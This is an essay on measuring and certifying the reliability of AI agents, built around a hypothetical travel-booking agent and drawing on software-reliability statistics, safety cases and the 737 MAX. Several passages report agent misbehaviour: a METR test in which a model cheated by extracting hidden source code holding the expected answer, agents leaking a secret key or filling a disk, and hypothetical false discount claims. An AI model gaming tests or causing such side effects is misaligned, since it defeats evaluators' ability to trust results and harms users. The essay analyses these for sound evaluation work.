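Testing finds the most frequent faults first, leaving those that are hardest to find and contribute least to the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a command and control system whose average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 seconds between its 40th and 130th failures. This less than fourfold improvement took almost twelve times as much total testing. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear only once in 5,000 years of running.

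Despite these figures, growth models could still work for an office agent with a limit of 1 percent, since Littlewood and Strigini consider such models accurate in many cases at modest levels of reliability. But Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, raises an objection that applies at every level. The latest repair may have introduced a new fault, and the earlier failures give no information about how serious that fault is. He recommends treating the repaired program as new and counting only the failure-free runs since the repair. Under this rule, if the vendor rewrites the travel agent's instructions to prevent the six failures, the vendor needs 149 new jobs without a failure.

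### What a failure-free period predicts

A buyer may care less about a limit on the failure rate than about how long the successes will continue. Littlewood and Strigini address this question with Bayesian statistics, which represents an observer's beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution and updates that distribution with test results.

They begin with an observer who considers every rate λ equally plausible. A system with rate λ survives a test of t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀). After a test without failures, the observer's distribution is therefore t₀e^(−λt₀), which favours low rates. The chance of surviving another t hours at a given rate is e^(−λt), and averaging this over the new distribution gives

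P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For even odds of surviving a billion hours, it would first have to be observed running for a billion hours without failing.

The formula works almost unchanged with jobs instead of hours. If the buyer tries the travel agent on 20 jobs and all succeed, the chance that the next 30 will also succeed is about 20 ÷ 50, or 40 percent. After 300 successes, it is about 91 percent. A short trial without failures is therefore weak evidence for the director who wanted a season of 30 trips without a failure.

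The result depends on the observer's initial beliefs, and there is no single correct way to represent ignorance. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different "noninformative" starting distributions can give conflicting advice when no failures have occurred. For example, replacing a flat distribution with a common alternative that gives low rates more weight raises the chance of another equally long failure-free period from 50 to about 71 percent. Littlewood and Strigini concede that their flat distribution is rather unrealistic, but switching to another noninformative distribution cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude between the rate a feasible test can support and the required rate. Only very strong prior beliefs could do that, and the observer would need to justify them with evidence from outside the test.

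### Slow systems and fast tests

Butler and Finelli describe an exception to their own argument. If a system receives inputs rarely in use but testers can run each test quickly, they can fit many years of use into a short time. The expected test time is

R × K × t ÷ P

where R is the time one test takes, K is the number of inputs per hour, t is the length of the mission and P is its permitted failure probability. With a tenth of a second per test and the same requirement of 10⁻⁹ for ten hours, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years. One that receives an input every hour needs 32 years, and one that receives an input every month needs 16 days.

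They doubt that this helps much in practice. Slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and a person or program must also check whether each answer is correct. Flight-control software, their main concern, receives at least ten inputs a second, and its designers can do little to change that.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, reports a case where fast testing works. His group at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory built an automatic test environment for a control algorithm already in military use. The environment ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. At that speed, one core would need about four hours to run the roughly 4.6 million successful cases required to claim a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per input at 99 percent confidence. The algorithm alone could process around a million cases a second, so the program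 that checked its answers took up nearly all the time.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their 1993 article, Littlewood and Strigini agree that fast, cheap computers have made much larger tests possible. The doubts then shift to whether the simulated environment and the checker can be trusted. They also object to being credited with a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴, on what testing can show. Whether a test is feasible depends on the failure rate claimed, the confidence wanted and the money available.

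### The cost of testing an office agent

The travel agent resembles Butler and Finelli's exception. A firm may give it one job a week, while the vendor can run hundreds of copies at once against simulated airlines and hotels. If a job takes 20 minutes, the 29,956 runs needed for a limit of 0.01 percent would take about 10,000 hours in total, or just over two days with 200 copies running at once.

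Testing copies in parallel can miss some failures. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object that a million copies running for an hour each are not equivalent to one copy running for a million hours. Their example is a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day. Thousands of fresh travel agents tested in the same two days would also miss any failure that appears only after a year of accumulated notes. The vendor can simulate other dates and supply old notes, but has to think of doing so. More broadly, Daniels and Tudor object that the formulas assume a constant probability of failure, which is often false for software that remembers anything.

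Grading the runs costs much more than carrying them out. Suppose a reviewer works 1,800 hours a year and needs half an hour per run to read the manager's request, check the bookings and decide whether the job failed. The table compares the grading needed for a test that allows no failures and a test that allows twelve. An agent whose failure rate is half the limit would usually pass the second test.

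| Limit on the failure rate | No failures allowed: runs | No failures allowed: grading | Up to 12 failures: runs | Up to 12 failures: grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 75 hours | 970 | 485 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 150 hours | 1,940 | 970 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,500 hours | 19,440 | 5.4 person-years |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 8.3 person-years | 194,400 | 54 person-years |

A vendor could easily afford the tests for a failure rate of 1 or 2 percent, and one with many customers could probably afford those for 0.1 percent. At 0.01 percent, even the shorter test would be a large expense, and the vendor would have to repeat it for every new version. With monthly updates, that would take about 100 full-time reviewers. Automatic grading would reduce the cost, but its mistakes would affect the measured failure rate.

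Nuclear engineers have run tests of about this size on a system with a much clearer task. Littlewood reports a test of about 46,000 failure-free demands on the computerised protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor, enough to support an upper limit of 10⁻⁴ on the probability of failure per demand at 99 percent confidence. He also says that the intensive testing considered in the system's evaluation was not statistically representative of operational demands, so assessors could not use it to support a direct reliability claim.

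The infeasibility argument does not apply to most office work, because a required failure rate of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 is at least a million times higher than 10⁻⁹. For high-stakes autonomous work, Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring between 99.9 and 99.999 percent accuracy. A vendor could test for the lower figure, but hardly any could test for the higher one, because a zero-failure test would take about 300,000 runs and 83 person-years of grading.

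The argument does hold for rare disasters counted across all of a vendor's customers. Suppose a vendor's agents carry out ten million jobs a year, and the vendor will accept at most one job in ten years that empties a client's bank account. The required rate is 10⁻⁸ per job, so a zero-failure test needs about 300 million runs. A program could check the account balance after each run, so the test would not need human graders. But at 20 minutes a run, it would still take 100 million hours, or nearly 14 months on 10,000 copies running continuously. Any change to the agent in that time would mean starting again.

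## What evidence besides testing can add

Testing can show that the travel agent fails on no more than one job in 50, but it can hardly show that the agent empties a client's bank account on fewer than one job in a hundred million. When testing falls short in this way, makers of safety-critical systems cite other evidence: a careful development process, the good record of similar products, a mathematical proof, or years of use. Littlewood and Strigini consider all of these and conclude that they may support slightly stronger claims than testing alone, but not claims of the very low failure rates that the most critical systems need.

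Evidence other than testing has to justify almost the whole claim. Suppose a program runs for a thousand hours in a test without failing. An observer who then gives it even odds of running for a million hours without failing must have more or less believed this before the test.

### Process, similar products and proof

Suppose a company has used the same development method n times, and every product has met its required failure rate. An observer who began by treating every success probability p for the method as equally plausible now has a distribution proportional to pⁿ. The mean of that distribution is the probability that the next product will also meet its requirement:

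∫pⁿ⁺¹dp ÷ ∫pⁿdp = (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1

After ten successes, the probability that the next product meets its requirement is 11/12. Reaching 99 percent takes 98 successes. Littlewood and Strigini think even these figures are probably optimistic, since most development methods have little quantitative evidence that their products met their requirements. If the requirement is a very low failure rate, only a great deal of use can show that earlier products met it.

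The formula also depends on the new product resembling the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether software that lands an aeroplane automatically is similar to software that carries out the pilot's commands in flight, and they know of no convincing measure of similarity. The travel agent's vendor might have sold a reliable agent for booking meeting rooms, but nobody can say how much that record should count for a new agent that buys flights.

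A proof can establish that a program matches its specification, or that a design has some useful property. However, proofs sometimes contain errors, and finding one doesn't reveal the program's true failure rate. Even a correct proof applies only to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may leave out something important. Bridge builders can allow for such omissions by making the bridge stronger than their calculations require, but software has no general equivalent of extra strength. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that they could not yet do so for any problem.

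The travel agent's vendor could try to prove a property of a small part of the product. Suppose a payment guard, a short conventional program between the agent and the company card, refuses any charge above €1,000 unless an employee has approved it. A programmer can specify that rule exactly, which nobody can do for a task like "sort out the team's travel".

Experience in use is better evidence of reliability than any of these, but it is available only after deployment. The Bell system's telephone switches in the United States, which ran complex software, reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Makers of conventional machinery can build on such a record by improving one weak part at a time and leaving each new design in service long enough to collect statistics. This works less well for software. In some large systems, repairs eventually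 became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Replacing an agent's language model is a large change, because the model makes nearly all the agent's decisions.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors usually have several kinds of evidence and often combine them informally. The computerised protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear plant originally had to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. According to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the computers. Regulators accepted the weaker figure on evidence such as the quality of the development process, and representative tests confirmed it only after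 the reactor was licensed.

At one stage, people seem to have reasoned that because they were fairly confident of a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as true. Bishop and colleagues calculate that, without any test results, an expert would need to be 99.91 percent confident of the 1 in 10,000 figure to justify this.

Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, needs only one or two beliefs about the failure rate from an expert. It considers every prior distribution (an assignment of probabilities to all possible failure rates) that agrees with those beliefs, and reports the most pessimistic result. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs one complete prior distribution, which hardly any expert can honestly supply.

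For example, an expert is 99 percent confident that a protection system fails on at most 1 in 2,000 demands, or 0.0005, and will say nothing more. Before any testing, the worst prior consistent with this puts 99 percent of the probability at exactly 0.0005 and the other 1 percent on a system that always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495

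This is 21 times the rate the expert was confident in, and nearly all of it comes from the expert's 1 percent doubt.

The system now handles 50 demands without a failure. One that always fails could not have done so, and the doubt must move to some lower failure rate z. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of failure on the next demand:

[0.99 × 0.0005 × 0.9995⁵⁰ + 0.01 × z(1 − z)⁵⁰] ÷ [0.99 × 0.9995⁵⁰ + 0.01 × (1 − z)⁵⁰]

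The 50 successes make a large z almost impossible, and a small z adds little risk. The worst value of z is about 0.02, which brings the result to 0.000573. Bishop and colleagues prove that no other prior consistent with the expert's belief gives a higher result.

The improvement is large, but little of it comes from the testing. Fifty successes without a failure would, on their own, only support an upper limit of about 6 percent on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence. The method keeps an assessor from relying on assumptions the expert never made, but its answer is wrong if the expert was wrong to be 99 percent confident.

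The most pessimistic prior also depends on the question. Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that a prior that is pessimistic about whether the failure rate is below a limit may not be the most pessimistic about whether the next thousand demands will all succeed. An assessor who reuses it for the second question can be too optimistic. They also cite work in which small departures from independence between test results changed the conclusions significantly.

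### Believing that a system has no faults

The method will never give a figure below 0.0005, however long the protection system in the example runs without failing. The expert said nothing about lower rates, so the worst prior keeps 99 percent of the probability at 0.0005.

Bishop and colleagues remove this floor by letting the expert give some probability to the system having no faults. Suppose the expert is still 99 percent confident that the system's probability of failure is 0.0005 or lower, but now also gives a 50 percent probability to its having no faults. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is about 0.00019, compared with 0.000504 without the new belief. This worst case keeps falling towards zero as successes accumulate.

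Bishop and colleagues think experts may find it easier to argue that a system is perfect than that it has a tiny failure rate. If a system does a very simple job, has a simple design and has passed formal verification, an expert can argue that its makers may have got it completely right. An expert who knows that a system is too complex to be perfect has no comparable argument that it fails only once in ten million demands.

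None of this reasoning applies to a language-model agent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, point out that engineers do not understand in detail how learned models work, so they have to treat such a model as a black box and rely on random testing, robustness checks and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby say these methods give very low confidence. In any case, the travel agent failed six times in 300 jobs, and one failure refutes a claim of perfection.

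The payment guard is a much better candidate. It does one simple thing, uses no machine learning, and is short enough for several people to check line by line. A vendor could reasonably assign some probability to its being fault-free. That would support a claim only about unapproved large payments, because the guard would still allow the agent to pay €400 for a ticket on the wrong day.

### Miles without a fatality

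Autonomous vehicles are a useful test of these ideas because their developers have extensive road data but must demonstrate very low accident rates. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. The RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety* calculated that a vehicle would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher. This is the zero-failure test with miles instead of jobs. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that the rate was 20 percent lower than human drivers', in a test that allows for some deaths, would take about 5 billion miles by RAND's estimate, or more than two centuries for the same fleet.

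Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, repeat the first calculation with conservative Bayesian inference. Their developer aims for a car a hundred times safer than a human driver and has a stated confidence θ, before any road testing, that the car has reached this goal. The worst prior places θ exactly at the goal, ε, and the remaining probability just above the human rate, p. There the claim is barely false, so a long run without fatalities counts against it as little as possible. Each successful mile slightly raises the odds that the claim is true, and 95 percent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. The number of miles is therefore approximately

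n = ln[19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ] ÷ (p − ε)

The car needs 69 million miles if θ is 90 percent, a quarter of RAND's figure, and 476 million if θ is 10 percent. Under the same formula, a developer who was already 95 percent confident would need no miles, so the source of that confidence matters more than the driving.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence in a self-driving car's safety before road testing could come from fairly simple safety systems that don't use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a stop. Engineers could verify these by conventional methods. But an earlier version of the study, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), describes how to justify strong enough beliefs as an unsolved problem.

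A fatality makes the conservative method far more demanding than RAND's. At the claimed rate, about 43 people would die over RAND's 5 billion miles. With that many deaths, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles. Under the assumptions of Zhao and colleagues, a developer who had completed the 69 million miles and then had one fatal accident would need roughly 1.5 billion more to make the same claim again. This is because, under the worst prior, a car that met its goal would be nearly perfect, so an accident strongly suggests that the car did not meet it.

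### How much detail the records need

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) later studied what happens when the records of such failures are incomplete. They consider a safety monitor that decides whether to let a car continue or to intervene. The monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger, but a basic log may record only that it failed.

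As long as the monitor never fails, the missing detail makes no difference. After one failure, an assessor with the basic log can regain the lost confidence once the monitor has made enough further correct decisions. But if the log identifies the failure as a false alarm, and the assessor has assumed only that the monitor's total failure rate is above zero, no number of correct decisions will restore that confidence. The worst prior allows for the possibility that a good monitor's rare failures are all missed dangers, in which case one false alarm proves that this monitor is not a good one. An assessor who also assumes a minimum rate for each kind of failure can regain confidence.

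Salako and Muhammad conclude that incomplete data, even when used conservatively, can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. The infinite test results from an extreme prior rather than from anything a real monitor did, so it is not much of a worry in itself. But the advice to record the kind of failure is sound and applies directly to office agents. A log that marks a trip as "failed" should also show whether the agent bought the wrong ticket or forgot to book one.

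Developers also have more data on how often a human driver takes over from the car. California requires manufacturers to report these takeovers, and the 2019 study applied eight reliability-growth models to 528 of them from 51 months of Waymo's testing. After the researchers corrected for the models' past errors, the best estimate was that the car had an even chance of going another 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next takeover.

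Zhao and colleagues consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe. The latest software change may have made the car much worse, as Littlewood warned about repairs. The statistic can also mislead, because drivers who trust a better car may stop paying attention and fail to take over when they should. If managers correct the travel agent's bookings less often each month, the agent may have improved, or the managers may have stopped reading the itineraries.

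### Staged deployment

A developer can start with a small deployment and expand it as evidence accumulates. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and others on "confidence bootstrapping" for autonomous vehicles, which links each expansion to a conservative lower bound on the probability of operating without failure over a limited future period. The approach keeps the risk small at first, and safe operation then supports stronger predictions.

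The payment guard can illustrate the calculation. Suppose the vendor gives even odds that the guard is fault-free, and it has correctly handled 1,000 attempts to charge too much. If it does have a fault, it fails on each attempt with some unknown probability x. The chance that it will also handle the next 100 correctly is

[0.5 + 0.5(1 − x)¹¹⁰⁰] ÷ [0.5 + 0.5(1 − x)¹⁰⁰⁰]

The minimum over all values of x is about 97 percent. For the next 1,000 attempts, the minimum is only 83 percent. A vendor that insists on 97 percent at every stage can therefore increase its total attempts by a tenth each time, and would need about 73 stages to go from a thousand attempts to a million. If it accepts 83 percent, it can double the total each time and needs ten stages.

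The agent itself cannot build up a record like this for ordinary failures, because if it fails on one job in 50, it will seldom complete even 100 in a row without a failure. The vendor could still limit the damage by starting with domestic rail trips for a few firms, then adding flights, and leaving large unsupervised payments until last.

### What survives a new version

It is often unclear how much of the evidence from an old version applies to a new one. Zhao and colleagues (2020) consider a car whose first version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. The developer is confident, but not certain, that the second version is at least as safe.

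| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last row requires more than the 69 million miles that a developer with no earlier version would need, because that figure assumes 90 percent confidence that the car being tested has met its engineering goal. For the second version, the developer believes only that it is probably no worse than the first, which is a weaker assumption.

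More evidence about the old version can even reduce confidence in the new one. Unless the developer is certain that the new version is no worse, the conservative assessor may take an extremely long record without fatalities as a sign that the old version was exceptionally good, and so suspect more strongly that the new one is worse. Salako and Muhammad (2026) mention later work in which evidence from earlier operation does help when data on the new version are scarce, but that work relies on prior confidence that the software is fault-free, a condition that is hard to meet for a language-model agent.

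The same method gives discouraging results for the travel agent. Suppose the vendor was 90 percent confident that version 4.2 failed on at most 1 percent of jobs, and 74 jobs without a failure then established with 95 percent confidence that it met the buyer's 2 percent limit. The vendor now replaces the language model, producing version 4.3. If it is 99 percent sure that the new version is no worse, it needs about 38 more successful jobs to establish the same limit. If it is 80 percent sure, it needs about 250, more than the 149 that an ordinary zero-failure test needs with no prior beliefs. A vendor with real doubts about the new model would do better to test it afresh.

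Replacing the model every few months also limits how much a vendor can learn from its use. A vendor whose agents do ten million jobs a year collects about 2.5 million results in three months, by which time it is about to retire that version. If none of those jobs emptied a customer's bank account, and customers report every such loss, the vendor could claim a rate below roughly 1.2 in a million at 95 percent confidence. That is a far lower limit than most vendors could establish before release, but it is still over a hundred times higher than the 10⁻⁸ required for that disaster.

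Evidence about unchanged parts of the system lasts longer. The proof of the payment guard remains valid when the model changes, as long as every payment still goes through the guard. Statistical results for the guard may not hold, since a new model may attempt different payments and expose a fault the old one never triggered. The vendor can also reuse its test jobs and grading rules, but has to run and grade the jobs again.

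### Safety cases

A safety case brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its author keeps dividing a main claim into smaller claims until evidence supports each one. Bloomfield and Rushby, who use the more general term "assurance case", want the smaller claims to imply the larger one without gaps. They also encourage reviewers to add "defeaters", which are specific doubts that the author must either refute or accept as remaining risks.

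The travel agent's vendor might claim that the agent cannot spend more than €1,000 of a client's money on one job without approval. It would argue that every payment goes through the guard and that the guard refuses any charge over €1,000, and it would offer a network diagram and a proof as evidence. A reviewer could object that the agent might split a €6,000 booking into seven payments, each under the limit. The objection would defeat the argument even though the proof is correct. The vendor would have to make the guard add up all the payments for a job and then revise the case.

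Bloomfield and Rushby say a safety case should deliver two judgments, one about how safe the system is and one about how confident anyone can be in that assessment. The safety judgment may be a number or a verbal category, like those in aviation, so a safety case does not have to contain a failure rate. Confidence is often stated even less precisely. Bishop and colleagues note that IEC 61508 attaches failure rates to its safety integrity levels but does not specify how confident an assessor must be that a system achieves them. A British study group on nuclear safety discussed requiring assessors to be "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable", by analogy with ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), but nobody had adopted the suggestion when Bishop and colleagues wrote.

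Attaching a number to the main claim of a safety case does not make up for weak evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby examined company and government frameworks for AI safety in 2024 and found only weak forms of assurance, such as red-teaming, and attempts to reduce risk by adjusting the model itself. They compare this to the fox guarding the henhouse. They would prefer developers to add separate, well-verified guards, as engineers do for other components they cannot fully trust.

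Guards protect only against dangers that somebody has thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from failing to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They attribute the accidents to requirements that did not deal properly with a hazard, as when the designers of the 737 MAX failed to allow for one faulty sensor. The developer of a general-purpose language model cannot list the hazards of every product that will use it, so the travel agent's vendor must identify many of them. The vendor would need to list the ways arranging a team's travel can go badly wrong, including harm to an employee whose medical condition nobody mentioned, to write a complete safety case.

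## What counts as a failure on an open-ended task

The travel agent's vendor could list dozens of ways a trip can go wrong and still not know which to count as failures. Because "sort out the team's travel" does not define success, the tester has to choose a standard. The tester could judge the result by the literal instruction, what the manager meant, the firm's stated limits, what a competent professional would have done, or the consequences. These standards give different results even for ordinary trips.

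| What happened | Literal instruction | User's intent | Stated constraints | Competent professional | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent bought a ticket for a team member on parental leave | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Rooms cost €10 a night more than the firm allows, but the manager does not mind | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| The agent chose a 40-minute connection, which everyone happened to catch | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
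| The agent bought ordinary tickets, and the organisers later cancelled the conference | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

### Five standards for the same trip

All four trips pass if judged by the literal instruction, because the manager asked for travel and the agent arranged it. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists fifteen ways applications built on language models go wrong. One is output that follows the instructions but breaks a business rule, which can go unnoticed because the software reports no error. A literal standard works better for a narrow request, such as a fully specified rail booking.

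The manager's intention is closer to what the firm is paying for. But the manager may never have thought about connections or trains, and an answer given after the trip will partly reflect how it turned out. A simulated test has no real manager, so someone has to write down the intention beforehand. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks such as filing an expense claim, does this for some tasks with a simulated user, a language model that answers the agent's questions from a fixed set of facts.

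Stated constraints are often easy to check. Rabanser and colleagues score them separately from task success. A language model checks each run against a list of constraints, such as not exposing personal data, and the compliance score is the share of runs without a violation. An agent can therefore complete every task and still have a low compliance score. But the list includes only the constraints somebody thought to write down. For example, few travel policies mention connection times.

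A professional standard can fill these gaps because it bases the verdict on the information available at the time of the decision. An experienced assistant would have avoided the 40-minute connection even though it worked, and nobody could blame her for the cancelled conference. But the standard has to allow a range of reasonable trips, since two experienced assistants might disagree about whether an hour is long enough for a connection, or whether to ask before spending €6,000.

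Judging an agent by the consequences of its actions avoids arguments about its conduct, but makes each result depend partly on luck. If the agent books a tight connection, for example, the result depends on whether the traveler misses it. Over many real trips the luck averages out, because travelers miss tight connections at the usual rate. In a simulation, nobody misses a connection unless the tester has included late flights. Consequences can also take weeks to appear.

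The definition of failure also depends on which consequences count. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliability, which concerns failures to meet a specification, from safety, which concerns failures that cause unacceptable harm. A system may fail often without harming anyone, or fail rarely but disastrously. If the vendor counts only large losses, its certificate is better evidence of safety than of how often the firm will have to rebook a trip.

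### The Boeing 737 MAX

Software can follow its designers' rules while the larger system fails. Boeing added a function called MCAS to the 737 MAX to counter the aeroplane's tendency to raise its nose in some conditions. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes how it worked in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). During manual flight with the wing flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor's reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air passed a threshold. Pilots could counter the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

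On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes before the aeroplane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, false readings activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died. On both flights, MCAS followed its activation rule in response to a falsely high reading.

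Boeing had classified unwanted MCAS activation as "major", which permits a far higher frequency than "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would promptly recognise and correct the tail movement. In simulator tests, Boeing moved the tail as MCAS would but did not simulate a false sensor reading, which would also have set off a vibrating control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The accident crews faced all of these together, and the NTSB found that they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The German broadcaster DW quotes Indonesian investigators as saying that the assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be incorrect.

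One part of the aeroplane did differ from its specification. The certified design included a warning for when the two sensors disagreed, but the delivered software showed it only on aeroplanes with an optional display that Lion Air had not chosen. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, concludes in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that the missing warning contributed to an engineer's failure to fix the faulty sensor. Testing against the specification could have revealed this error, but not the mistaken assumption about pilots.

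The same sensor fault had activated MCAS on the aeroplane's previous flight, but a different crew landed safely. If only deaths counted as failures, the system would have succeeded on that flight and failed on the next, even though both had the same dangerous fault.

The travel agent's vendor might classify a wrong date as a minor failure, assuming the manager will notice it in the itinerary. To justify that assumption, the vendor would have to find out how carefully busy managers read itineraries. The vendor also has to decide whether to define failure by what the agent does or by how the trip turns out, which is usually what a buyer cares about. If a conference website gives the wrong month and the agent copies it, the agent has followed its rules, but the team still misses the conference.

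### Partial success

Suppose the agent books everything for five colleagues but leaves a sixth without a hotel room. *OSWorld 2.0* reports two scores for such cases. The partial score gives credit for the checkpoints an agent meets, of which each task has about 27 on average. The stricter score counts a task only if its final score is 1, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which tests its own agent on the same benchmark.

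The best agent in the original tests, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 percent of tasks but had a partial score of 54.8 percent. The choice of score can also change the ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2 percent of tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13 percent, but GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score, 49.5 percent against 48.9 percent.

When a task has many parts, an agent can earn a high partial score and still have a low completion rate. For example, an agent with an independent 95 percent chance of meeting each of 27 checkpoints will meet all 27 only about 25 percent of the time.

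Partial scores help developers track whether an agent is improving, but they don't measure how useful the unfinished work is. A traveler may need only ten minutes to book a missing hotel room, but may have no ticket at all if the agent did everything except pay. The vendor could count an incomplete trip as a failure unless the agent clearly reports what is missing while somebody can still arrange it at about the same price. Under this rule, an agent that declared an incomplete trip finished would also fail.

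### Side effects and forbidden methods

An agent can also cause harm while doing everything the user asked. *OSWorld 2.0* describes an agent that uploaded a project to a code-sharing site with a secret access key still in one of the files. Another found that the computer had about 398 megabytes free, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk.

If an AI agent booking travel emails everyone's passport numbers to the whole office, checking only the tickets and hotel rooms won't reveal it. The tester has to examine everything the agent could have changed, including calendars and sent messages, then decide which changes were harmful. For example, moving a meeting that clashes with the flight might be intrusive, or it might be what a good assistant would do.

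Forbidden methods make failure hard to judge in a different way, because the user may be happy with the result. For example, the agent might stay within the budget by claiming academic discounts that nobody on the team is entitled to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had a similar problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

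METR was estimating the model's time horizon, here the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

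METR normally counts cheating as failure. Discarding the runs that involved cheating instead left no data for several long tasks that were important to the estimate. METR considers none of the resulting estimates robust.

Discarding runs can also make a failure rate look too low. Suppose the travel agent arranges 950 trips properly, fails on 20, and completes another 30 by claiming false discounts. Its failure rate is 5 percent if the runs with false discounts count as failures, 2 percent if they count as successes, and 2.1 percent if the tester discards them. The firm would be responsible for the false discounts, so it should count those runs as failures.

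The instructions still have to make clear what the agent may not do. METR believes a task's wording can affect how often models cheat. The vendor of the travel agent should therefore test it with the rules customers will give it.

### Questions, abstentions and repairs

Agents in *OSWorld 2.0* often guessed when they should have asked the user. Counting every question as a failure would encourage guessing, but an agent that asks fifteen questions has handed much of the job back to the manager. A question is needless if the agent could have found the answer in the calendar or the travel policy. The vendor might allow one or two needless questions per job and count any more than that as a failure. Failing to ask a necessary question is more serious, even if the agent guesses correctly, because its next guess may be wrong.

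The denominator also depends on whether it includes abstentions, the jobs an agent declines or passes to a person. Suppose the travel agent receives 1,000 jobs, abstains on 200, and fails on 16 of the other 800. It failed on 2 percent of the jobs it attempted and 1.6 percent of those it received. If every abstention counts as a failure, the rate is 21.6 percent.

None of these figures is enough alone. An agent could reduce the 1.6 percent to zero by declining every job, and in the 21.6 percent, a sensible refusal counts the same as a ticket to the wrong city. A certificate could give the failure rate on attempted jobs together with the share of jobs attempted, which is 80 percent here. The agent should also abstain before it does anything expensive, because handing the job back after buying three non-refundable tickets is closer to a failure than to a refusal.

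Sometimes an agent notices its own mistake. For example, it might buy a ticket for March, find that the conference is in April, and cancel for free. Under Avižienis and colleagues' distinction between errors and failures, the agent has made an error but has not failed. If cancelling costs €80, the tester must decide how large a loss to tolerate before counting it as a failure.

The vendor should record repaired mistakes even when they do not count as failures. Suppose the agent picks the wrong date in 40 of 1,000 jobs and cancels 36 of those bookings for free. Four jobs fail, a rate of 0.4 percent. If airlines ended free cancellation, the same agent might fail on 4 percent. In *OSWorld 2.0*, less than 7 percent of agents' activity went to recovering from and repairing mistakes, so a vendor should not assume an agent will correct most of its errors.

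### One thousand runs under four definitions

Suppose the vendor runs the agent on 1,000 new jobs, and the reviewers agree completely about what happened in each. In 20 runs, somebody lacks a ticket or a room. In another 30, the agent exceeds a stated limit, such as the maximum price of a hotel. In 50 more, it makes a decision it should have referred back, such as spending €6,000 without asking. Another 10 have harmful side effects, such as the email with passport numbers. Each definition in the table below also counts the failures in the rows above it.

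| What counts as a failure | Failures | Failure rate | Upper bound at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing bookings | 20 | 2% | 2.9% |
| Also broken limits | 50 | 5% | 6.3% |
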